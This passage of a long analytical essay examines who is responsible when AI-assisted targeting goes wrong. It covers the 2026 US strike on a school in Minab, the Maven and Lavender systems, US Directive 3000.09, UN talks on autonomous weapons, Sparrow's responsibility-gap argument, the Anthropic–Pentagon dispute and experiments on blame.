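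The mistake began with an outdated database entry. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies American forces with intelligence on foreign militaries, had classified the building as part of the naval base, which it had once been. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, reportedly used this entry to prepare the strike without checking it against recent images. A preliminary military inquiry reached the same conclusion in March, according to press reports.

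An anonymous US official told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years ago, but that the finding was not shared widely enough among agencies and military staffs. According to Bloomberg's sources, as summarised by Shafirko (2026) for the Russian state broadcaster Vesti, the analyst recorded the change in a digital tool that was not connected to the official database used for choosing targets. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites CNN's sources, who said that a separate surveillance tool detected the change and that the finding never reached the database. The two accounts may describe the same event.

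Three anonymous sources told CNN that the Pentagon's software for preparing targets also had a safeguard, alerts that warned of outdated intelligence on Iran. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. It isn't clear whether any of the alerts concerned the school's own entry or whether they all concerned the Iranian data in general.

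A separate list might have protected the school even though the DIA's entry was wrong. The Pentagon keeps no-strike lists of hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected sites. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon set up at the direction of Congress in late 2022, was updating these lists when Pete Hegseth became defence secretary and sharply cut its staff. Wes Bryant, who ran the office's assessments of civilian harm, told AP that the cuts ended this work and that people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date.

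Bryant spoke under his own name, so this part is easier to check than most. But the cuts can't have caused the original mistake, because the building had been a school for years before the office existed. They removed one chance of finding the mistake, though even a fully staffed office might not have checked Minab by February.

The speed of the campaign made any remaining mistakes more dangerous. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in a day. According to an Airwars analysis cited by AP, the attackers targeted more sites in the opening days than at the start of other recent American or Israeli campaigns, including Gaza. If one in 1,000 entries on a target list wrongly lists a civilian building as military, a day with 1,000 targets will include one such building on average.

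### The Maven Smart System

Maven is a decision-support system, software that gathers data and proposes options for a person to approve. The American company Palantir built it on Gotham, an older product that police forces and private companies also use. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), an article on the news site Semafor, reports that Maven combines satellite images, radar, reports from human sources and other data in one program. It can suggest targets, help to rank them, and work out which munitions and how much fuel an attack would need. An officer can then plan the strike by clicking and dragging, which takes minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take.

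Maven also uses large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, to scan and summarise documents. A chatbot apparently played no decisive part in choosing the target in Minab, according to heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran*, although early speculation centred on Claude.

Maven is advisory, like the triage agent that recommended a bed and left the decision to a doctor. Unlike an autonomous weapon, it does not launch strikes itself. People approved the strike on Minab, and the Tomahawks flew to the coordinates they had received.

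*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose weapons. The officials were describing the campaign as a whole. Albergotti's sources say that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the base in Minab would have been a "deliberate" target that people had selected long before the war. Both accounts could be true, since software can give a high priority to a building that a person put on the target list years earlier.

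Critics of Maven often cite its accuracy. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. The figures are old and have little relevance to Minab, where the planners' difficulty was knowing who now used the building rather than recognising it in a picture. Information about its current use was already in another tool.

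### Human error or too much trust in AI

Albergotti's article, published on 18 March, cites former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign, most of them unnamed. They blame the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photos to build target lists, and think AI would probably not have made this mistake. A scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school, and image-comparison software could have spotted the new walls and entrance. Human reviewers normally check each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for such a comparison if something seems odd. It is unclear whether anyone asked for one in Minab.

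Six months later, Bloomberg published a different account, based on officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. According to Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, the officials said that flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI all contributed. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) summarises the findings similarly. Erfan adds that the military relied on an AI targeting system for work that used to take human analysts hours, which matches Maven's purpose. But Erfan's headline overstates the evidence, since the story lists AI as one of four causes and the Pentagon has published no findings that blame it.

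Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data. That is fair about the wrong entry, which the DIA wrote, but it leaves open some questions about the software, such as how prominently it displays an entry's age and how easily a user can dismiss a warning. These design choices affect what a hurried officer does, and it isn't publicly known whether Palantir or the Pentagon made them.

The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest, because Albergotti's sources explain how the wrong information got onto the list and Bloomberg's explain why nobody removed it. A program that cuts planning from days to minutes can remove the slow work during which somebody might have noticed the playground, even though it doesn't corrupt the entry itself. Just Security suggests that if Maven or a similar tool took in old DIA codes without checking them, it may have given the mistake "a false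 aura of analytical confidence". This would be a form of automation bias.

If CNN's sources are right, commanders accepted the software's list of targets but bypassed its warnings about the list, so automation bias can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps the warnings were so common that commanders stopped taking them seriously, although that is speculation.

Semafor's sources probably overestimate what better AI would have done. A person or a tool had already detected the change at Minab. A system with better detection would have produced the same finding and stored it in the same unconnected place.

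### Who could have taken the school off the list

The American military treated a decade-old classification as current, much as Ben's software did with old blood results in the invented hospital. In both cases, no one person had all the relevant knowledge. In Minab, the analyst knew that the building was a school, but the commanders who approved targets apparently didn't.

But if CNN's account is accurate, the commanders, unlike Anna, had a warning that their information was old. They had the authority to order a check and specialists to carry it out.

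The commanders also had time, which is usually the missing part of practical control. Vasquez had a few seconds to save Elaine Herzberg, but the base in Minab had been in the same place for years, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war. Hypothetically, if 200 of 1,000 targets carried a warning and an analyst needed three hours to check each one, the work would take 600 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 75 analysts. American intelligence has thousands of people working on target lists, according to Albergotti. The real number of outdated entries may have been much higher, but that would have given the commanders even more reason to distrust the list. They could have checked the buildings closest to homes and streets first and left the rest for later in the week.

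Other people had some control too. Whoever ran the two intelligence tools could have connected them at any time in the previous seven years. American doctrine also places a military lawyer at each level of the targeting process, but a lawyer who is told that a building is part of a naval base has no obvious reason to object. Just Security therefore describes the failure as systemic. That describes the cause well, but the commanders were the last people known to have had both a reason to doubt the list and the power to act on that doubt.

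### Lavender in Gaza

Israel's use of a system called Lavender raises a related problem, in which a person approves every target but has very little time for each. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described it in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, citing six anonymous intelligence officers. According to them, Lavender scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to check that the person was a man. The officers said the army knew about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

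One officer spending 20 seconds on each person could review all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. An error rate of 10% would mean 3,700 people marked by mistake. A reviewer who checks only for a male name or voice would catch a few of those errors but miss any man wrongly marked as a militant.

The Israeli army denied the account, saying that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently examine whether each target is lawful. The officers' claims are detailed and broadly consistent, but outsiders can't check them against the army's records.

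If the officers are right, Lavender's output was a guess about a person, and reviewers would have needed far longer to test it. In Minab the fact to check was simple, and a single recent photograph might have corrected the error. The American failure is in that sense less excusable, even though the software seems to have played a smaller part.

### Distinction and precautions

The law of armed conflict allows attacks only on military objectives, a rule known as distinction. Under the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a building's status depends on "the circumstances ruling at the time", so it does not matter that the school was once part of a base. If attackers are unsure whether a school is a military objective, they must presume it is civilian. The United States has not joined the protocol, but Just Security notes that states widely accept these rules as binding custom.

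American practice is more lenient in that an attack complies with the principle of distinction if the attacker reasonably believed, in good faith, that the target was military. This protects commanders who must act on imperfect information, but it does not settle whether their belief was reasonable.

That depends largely on a second rule, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target. What is feasible varies with the circumstances, and planners dealing with a fixed building on a decades-old list can check far more than a platoon under fire. Just Security finds the use of such old data hard to reconcile with the rule, because even unclassified satellite images showed what the building had become. Human Rights Watch takes the same view in its statement *Iran*, and its Washington director, Sarah Yager, said the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

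Commanders decide how large an opening attack will be, which weakens the possible defence that nobody could recheck every target in an attack of this size. If they have time to verify only 600 targets, the rule gives them a reason to strike only 600. There may be an exception when delay would let a dangerous enemy escape or fire first. Since a building can't escape, the exception would apply here only if there were evidence that striking this one was urgent.

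### Whether anyone committed a crime

Breaking these rules is not always a crime. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge for a conviction. Just Security concludes that the strike probably falls well short of that standard, because nobody who chose the target seems to have known that the building was a school.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, disagreed in September. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the experts concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. They did not conclude that anyone had meant to kill children. They argued that the United States had failed to update its databases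 or confirm that the building was military, and had acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) quotes this passage from the report.

The disagreement is partly about law, since the mission treats recklessness as enough for a war crime and Just Security does not, and partly about what the commanders knew. Just Security's analysis assumes that nobody had warned them specifically about the misclassification. A general warning that Iranian data was old would strengthen the case for recklessness but would not prove that the commanders knew of the error. An alert on the school's own entry would be much more damaging, so the case may depend on whether the Pentagon's files show one.

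Judging by its chair's description of the evidence, the mission had no access to those files. In UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026), she lists 73 witnesses, satellite images, videos, photographs, expert information and 75 documents from the Iranian government, for a report that also covers Iran's killing of protesters. The mission could not enter Iran. The evidence is good on what the school was and what hit it, but much weaker on what American officers were thinking.

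Command responsibility, another possible route, makes commanders answerable for crimes by their subordinates that they failed to prevent or punish. Just Security says that the commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded clear information about it. The Rome Statute applies that test to civilian superiors, while military commanders can be guilty if they should have known. Both tests require that a subordinate committed a crime. If everyone below the commander sincerely believed that the building was part of a base, there may have been no crime.

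Just Security's more realistic suggestion is a charge of dereliction of duty under American military law. A court-martial can convict service members who knew or should have known of a duty and failed to perform it, even through negligence. Prosecutors wouldn't need to show that anyone meant to hit a school, but they would have to connect the failure to a particular person, which is difficult when the mistake passed through several agencies over many years. The offence doesn't apply to civilians, which rules out charging Hegseth, civilian analysts or Palantir's employees with it.

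Such a prosecution could easily create a moral crumple zone. The offence covers both a senior commander who bypassed warnings and a junior officer who copied coordinates from an official database, as the job required. The commander would be a fairer defendant, but the junior officer may be the easiest person to identify.

A state answers for violations by its armed forces and owes reparation for them, so the United States can be responsible even if no individual is guilty. The mission called for full compensation for the victims, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). But its report isn't binding, and CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission can't bring criminal cases. A White House spokesperson called the body that set up the mission "unserious", and the State Department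 said it gave the findings no credibility. The families in Minab have no equivalent of the insurer who would pay for Hugo's broken leg in Leeds.

### The military investigating itself

States have a duty to investigate credible allegations that their forces broke the law of war, and the Pentagon's own rules also require it. The military is well placed to investigate because only it can read the target files, see who dismissed which alert and order its officers to give evidence. But the people with access to the evidence may also have the most to lose from it.

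The military usually assesses the results of a notable strike in three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the missiles hit their target. Cohen's sources say that within a week these stages had indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, the Defense Intelligence Agency normally examines all the available intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered this.

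A US official told CNN that a separate investigation had replaced this stage because such a serious incident needed an investigator independent of Central Command and every agency involved in the strike. This is sensible, because the DIA would otherwise have been reviewing the consequences of its own database entry. One of Cohen's sources replied that both reviews could have gone ahead at the same time.

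The Pentagon gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, whom it hasn't named. The general submitted a report in April, which went to Central Command, whose own officers had prepared the strike. Central Command was still reviewing it in the summer. The official said the delay was because the failures went back years and needed more examination. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command also limited the interviews to a handful of officers, so commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran missed possible lessons.

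The sources suspect a political motive. In 2025 a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director, Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. An officer asked to write a frank report on Minab would probably have remembered his dismissal, whatever the reason for it. Hegseth also has a conflict of interest, because he has a say in when the public sees a report that may criticise his own staff cuts.

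Trump first blamed Iran. In June he said that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose, but later that month he told reporters, "I don't think it was us." In July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, and suggested that pictures of missile fragments could be AI-generated. By contrast, after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month, although it later decided not to punish anyone.

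Members of Congress have pressed for an answer with little success. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers demanded the findings on 13 July. About two dozen Democratic senators wrote to Hegseth that nothing justified withholding an unclassified account. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, also told AP that Congress had received too little information.

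In October Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff not to release the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). By October the Pentagon had announced no discipline for the strike. After the crash in Tempe, by contrast, an agency independent of Uber published the car's data almost second by second. A similar body for military strikes would need access to secret files and would have to withhold some of its findings, but it could tell the families in Minab who dismissed the warnings and why.

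## Rules on human judgment over autonomous weapons

American officers approved the target in Minab, even if they relied on old information. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, doesn't need such approval. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. In the United States the main rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive is internal policy, so the department can rewrite it without approval from Congress.

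### Directive 3000.09

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon still counts as autonomous if an operator is watching and can call off the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A missile that a pilot fires at a particular ship is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it guides itself to the ship.

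The Department of Defense's directive has several exclusions, including mines, cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and any system that isn't a weapon. The last exclusion presumably covers decision-support software such as Maven, which proposes targets but doesn't fire at them.

Designers must build both kinds of weapon to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't specify what level is appropriate. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on these weapons, the United States said the right level varies with the weapon and the circumstances. It added that human judgment requires people to be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually. A commander may therefore satisfy the directive by launching a suitable weapon for a suitable purpose in a suitable place. The directive does not require a person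 to approve each attack, although many people believe it does.

It does impose other duties. According to the Department of Defense's own summary, a weapon must have performed reliably under realistic conditions, and the people who authorise or operate it must take appropriate care and obey the law of war. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions or, if it can't, stop or get further input from an operator.

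The Pentagon requires a senior review of autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, according to DoD ManTech, its manufacturing technology programme. Three officials must approve each time, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some autonomous weapons that an operator supervises, such as the guns and missiles that defend a ship against a sudden attack. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need.

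Officials review a type of weapon, possibly years before anyone uses it. Their review is closer to the British procedure for authorising a self-driving car than to an officer's approval of a target. They can ask how often the software mistakes a bus for a tank, but they can't know where buses will be during a particular attack.

Critics have focused on the word "appropriate". The Arms Control Association noted that the 2023 revision again left the phrase unexplained, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity. The ambiguity was deliberate, and the think tank CNAS (2023) says the phrase is central to the American position at the United Nations and that changing it would have been very significant. There is a good case for some flexibility, because a crew defending a ship from missiles has seconds to act, while a crew hunting for a parked truck may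 have hours. But the department that wants the weapon also decides how much human judgment is appropriate.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

The 2023 version of the directive appears to still be in force in December 2026. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has since proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that staff now have deadlines for setting it up. As the military buys more of these weapons, it matters more which of them the directive treats as autonomous.

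Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and favours updating the Pentagon's definitions over replacing them.

One difficulty is that the word "select" is ambiguous. An operator who directs a weapon to attack the three tanks on a certain bridge has clearly selected a group of targets. If the instruction is to attack any tank in a valley, the operator has still selected something, but the weapon's software will determine which vehicles qualify. If that second weapon is classed as semi-autonomous, it does not have to go through the senior review.

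Another difficulty is that the directive defines semi-autonomous weapons by what they are intended to do. A drone intended to wait for an operator to select its target may need only a software update to select targets without one.

The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons addressed both problems in September 2026. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, its chair said that the group's description depends on what a system "is capable of", not the purpose it was designed for. A weapon fits the description if personnel give it only a category and it determines which objects belong, but not if it attacks a specific group that they have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. On this reading, the weapon in the valley is autonomous. The group's report doesn't bind the Pentagon, but the Pentagon could easily adopt the distinction.

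### What the Red Cross and many states want

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has called for binding international rules on autonomous weapons since 2021. It wants to ban those whose effects people can't sufficiently predict and those that target human beings. For the rest, it wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. These weapons could be used only where there are no civilians, and people would have to be able to supervise them, intervene and switch them off in time. The proposed rules are meant to preserve "meaningful human control".

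The American phrase refers to judgment, which a commander can exercise once, before launch. "Control" suggests that someone can still affect what happens afterwards, or has at least restricted it tightly in advance. Under the directive, the Pentagon decides each level of judgment, whereas the Red Cross wants the limits set in a treaty that other states could invoke.

Neither standard simply requires a person to press a button, which may be wise, because approval can be a formality. Witnesses told a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions in which AI plays a part (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were concerned that software might propose targets faster than people could verify them.

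The problem is partly staffing. If software proposes 120 targets an hour to one officer, she has 30 seconds for each. With 40 officers, each target could get 20 minutes, but the army would lose much of the speed it bought the software for. More time also isn't enough if the officers see only what the software shows them. The radiologists who missed unmarked cancers faced no wartime deadlines, yet they searched less thoroughly when the software found nothing. A rule that required approval without specifying how much time and independent information officers must have could produce the "nominal human control" that delegates at the UN talks have criticised.

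### A drone that loses its radio link

An invented case shows how the two standards differ. Ines, an army captain, sends an armed drone to look for mobile rocket launchers in a district of 100 square kilometres. It is allowed to search for up to an hour. An operator normally approves every attack over a radio link, but after 20 minutes the enemy jams the link. The drone carries on alone, finds a long truck with tubes on the back, classifies it as a launcher and destroys it. The tubes are water pipes, and the attack kills the driver, Jamal.

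If the designers never meant the drone to pick its own targets, it has malfunctioned. The 2012 directive explicitly barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from responding to a lost link by attacking targets that no authorised operator had selected. Whoever designed and tested the drone would be mainly at fault, unless Ines knew about the problem.

Suppose instead that the designers meant the drone to carry on, and senior officials approved it. The attack could then comply with the directive, because Ines chose its purpose, place and hour. Whether that was an appropriate level of judgment depends heavily on the district.

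Suppose the software recognises 90% of launchers and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for launchers. In a desert district with three launchers and five civilian trucks, it would on average pick out 2.7 launchers and 0.05 trucks if it saw them all, so fewer than 2% of its targets would be civilian. In a farming district with three launchers and 300 civilian trucks, it would pick out 2.7 launchers and three trucks, so more than half of its targets would be civilian. The drone's test results are the same in both districts, so Ines can't judge the risk from them alone. The officials who approved the drone couldn't have judged the risk at all without knowing where she would send it.

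The Red Cross's rules would forbid the flight over the farming district because civilians are there. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN expert group, contains a weaker version of the same idea. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and says states should limit the targets, duration, area and number of attacks. States should also ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it deactivates or destroys itself. Ines can't deactivate a drone she can't reach, but the "and/or" would allow it to keep searching for targets if it was built to shut itself down later.

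| What the drone does after losing the link | Under Directive 3000.09 | Under the Red Cross's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Stops attacking and flies home | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Acceptable |
| Attacks only a launcher the operator had already picked | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review | Probably acceptable, if the launcher hasn't moved among civilians |
| Picks any vehicle that looks like a launcher | Autonomous, so it normally needs senior review but no approval of each attack | Unacceptable near civilians, and doubtful elsewhere because nobody can step in |

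The drone that killed Jamal fails on tracking, because the truck's real cargo was a decisive reason not to attack but had no effect on what the drone did. Whether it also fails on tracing is less certain, because Ines might well understand the drone and accept that Jamal's family could blame her.

A careful commander would probably keep the third drone away from the farming district under either standard. The Red Cross's approach matters when a commander is careless or under pressure from superiors for quick results, because it gives outsiders a definite rule to apply. However, a ban on use near civilians would sometimes protect an enemy who deliberately places launchers among them, as some do.

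### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that regulates arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block any decision.

The expert group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the agreed text "a monumental result", according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes the weapons, confirms that the laws of war apply to them, and contains a requirement for control and human judgment, along with measures to reduce risk and ensure accountability.

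The UN text could have been stricter. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that the United States and Russia forced the removal of a requirement for humans to review targets selected by AI. According to Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, the two countries' diplomats also deleted wording about "predictable and reliable" operation during the last 15 hours. The Post's sources were anonymous, but Austria's delegate complained publicly a week later that "a few delegations" had made last-minute changes and that important paragraphs were gone. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch still considered the remaining text a sufficient basis for a treaty.

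States also disagree about what they accepted. Turkey put on record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and don't mean "requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia told the United Nations meeting that human control is important but that each state should choose its form. If every state may choose, the requirement is hardly stricter than the Pentagon's directive.

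The review conference in Geneva in November had to decide what to do with the report. A clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened in closed meetings. By Friday it had become a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain, and during the night it became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3.30 a.m. both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

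Løvold favours a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in corridors, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports the same outcome. The expert group has two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft a text, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

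The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument, though JURIST describes them more cautiously as supporting one or open to negotiating it. Those states could leave the convention's talks and write a treaty elsewhere, as others did with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Russia and the United States could not veto such a treaty, but they never joined either of the earlier ones, and a ban that binds neither country would not change Ines's position if she served in one of their armies.

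### Sparrow's argument for a responsibility gap

Some governments want new rules partly because they see an accountability gap. According to ThePrint, in den Bosch explained in March that the laws of war place obligations on states and individuals, not on machines. The philosopher Robert Sparrow developed the worry about accountability into an argument against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007).

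Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by an AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. It does so for a reason, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, and not because of a malfunction. A human pilot who acted for the same reason would be a war criminal. Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe even our enemies that much respect. He then looks for the person responsible for the bombing.

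Programmers are the most obvious people to blame, but hard to hold responsible if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong people, because the army accepted that risk by using it. A more autonomous system also makes more choices that its programmers neither foresaw nor controlled. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices with blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

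The commander who sent the aircraft could also be held responsible. Officers already answer for artillery shells that land in the wrong place, and an army could treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow considers this unfair if the weapon really chooses its own targets. The commander's orders influence what it does but don't determine it, so the commander would be blamed for a decision she didn't make.

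Sparrow argues that we can't hold the machine itself responsible either, because it can't suffer and so can't be punished. A machine that could suffer in the necessary way would have a moral status close to ours, so sending it to war would no longer spare anyone from danger. Since nobody can fairly be held responsible for the bombing, Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong.

### Commanders and shared responsibility

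The legal scholar Michael Schmitt replied to such arguments in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2013) by pointing out that a person always decides to deploy the weapon. If Ines sends a drone over a farming district knowing that half its targets will be civilian, she has done wrong at launch, whichever targets the drone then selects. She is still at fault if it selects Jamal's truck, because she let a machine pick targets when she had good reason to expect such a choice.

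*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) gives a real example of an officer accepting responsibility. In 2009 Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in a 27-hour battle in Afghanistan. Radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching, and he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

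Ramos concludes that people must keep making lethal decisions in close ground combat, though he accepts that autonomous weapons may work in open ocean or at high altitude. His story supports only part of this conclusion, because human judgment failed on the ridge and he says AI might have helped by flagging contradictions in the reports. The story does illustrate that an officer can answer for a mistake that anyone in his position might have made.

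A person can have to answer for a mistake without being guilty of a crime. If Ines had flown her drone over the empty desert, with good intelligence and a thoroughly tested weapon, and it had still killed Jamal, she would owe an explanation, as Baum and colleagues hold for anyone who gives an agent its instructions. Her government could compensate his family, but a court would have little reason to convict her. Command responsibility wouldn't help prosecutors either, because it requires a crime by a subordinate and a drone can't commit one.

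Part of Sparrow's responsibility gap therefore remains when everybody acted reasonably. Honest mistakes by human soldiers leave the same gap, and few people think this alone makes war impermissible. Sparrow's aircraft is more disturbing because it killed prisoners for a reason, so the deaths look like murder even though nobody can be called the murderer. A drone that mistakes pipes for rocket tubes is much more like a stray shell. Sparrow's objection will get stronger if armies use agents that plan and weigh options for themselves.

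Another reply is that Sparrow considers each candidate separately, as though one of them had to bear all the responsibility. Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that responsibility can be shared among the developers, officers and political leaders who together set the limits within which a weapon acts. The Florida jury similarly divided the fault between Tesla and the driver.

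Dividing responsibility works well for compensation, where each party can pay its part. It works less well for punishment, since a criminal court can't find someone one-fifth guilty of a killing. There may also be too little fault to share. If the programmers disclosed the error rate, the officials read it and Ines chose a sensible area, their combined contributions may still not make anyone a wrongdoer. The UN's December 2025 draft states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". Sparrow would agree, but ruling out the machine doesn't establish that any of the people were at fault.

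Dividing responsibility does help prevent harm. An army could name in advance who answers for the error rate, the choice of area and the decision to keep flying without a link. If Jamal then died, investigators would at least know whom to ask about each.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, which supplies the Claude AI models, tried to set some of the limits itself. It had won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company accept all lawful uses.

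Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a statement on 26 February that current AI models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. But he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

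The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for either purpose. It objected to a private company having a say in military operations. In its view, the law and elected officials decide what the armed forces may do, and a commander shouldn't have to wonder during a war whether a supplier approves.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage or spy on government systems. Anthropic sued in March. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. She noted that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a designation made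 under a separate procurement law. It gave more weight to the risk of judges managing the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war than to one company's financial losses. In April 2026 one designation was suspended and the other remained in force, and neither court had made a final ruling on whether they were lawful.

The Pentagon's democratic argument is serious. Nobody elected Anthropic, and another supplier might attach conditions that most voters would dislike. But "all lawful uses" is broad, because there is no treaty on autonomous weapons and the directive doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Anthropic's clause would have been stricter than the government's own rules.

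A clause of this kind also gives a supplier only part of what practical control requires. Anthropic knows more than any officer about how its model fails and could refuse in advance, but it would have little information about a secret operation and no time to intervene in one. Still, if it sells a model for use in a weapon knowing that the model is too unreliable for it, it becomes harder to argue that only the commander should answer for the result.

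The military can also go to another supplier. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. The contract wording OpenAI published, which cites Directive 3000.09, bars its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The Pentagon can rewrite that directive, which could change how much the clause forbids.

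## Experiments on who gets the blame

Prosecutors, juries and military investigators decide who answers for real failures. Psychologists study how ordinary people assign blame, mostly through vignettes, which are short invented stories. The researchers change one detail, such as whether a pilot is a person or an AI, and compare readers' answers.

These experiments measure perceived blame, which is how much people think someone is to blame. This can differ from deserved blame, which is how much blame that person ought to get, given what they knew and could have changed. In the invented hospital, someone who hears only that Anna approved the ranking would probably blame her more than she deserves, because they wouldn't know that her screen left out how old the blood results were.

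### Sharing a mistake with an AI

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to imagine assessing loan applications at a bank. Half had an AI system as their teammate and half had a human colleague. In the scenario, the bank received complaints that it had set clients' borrowing limits according to their backgrounds, and an internal audit found the team responsible. Participants weren't told which member of the team had made the mistake or who had acted last. They divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 (all the teammate's) to 100 (all their own).

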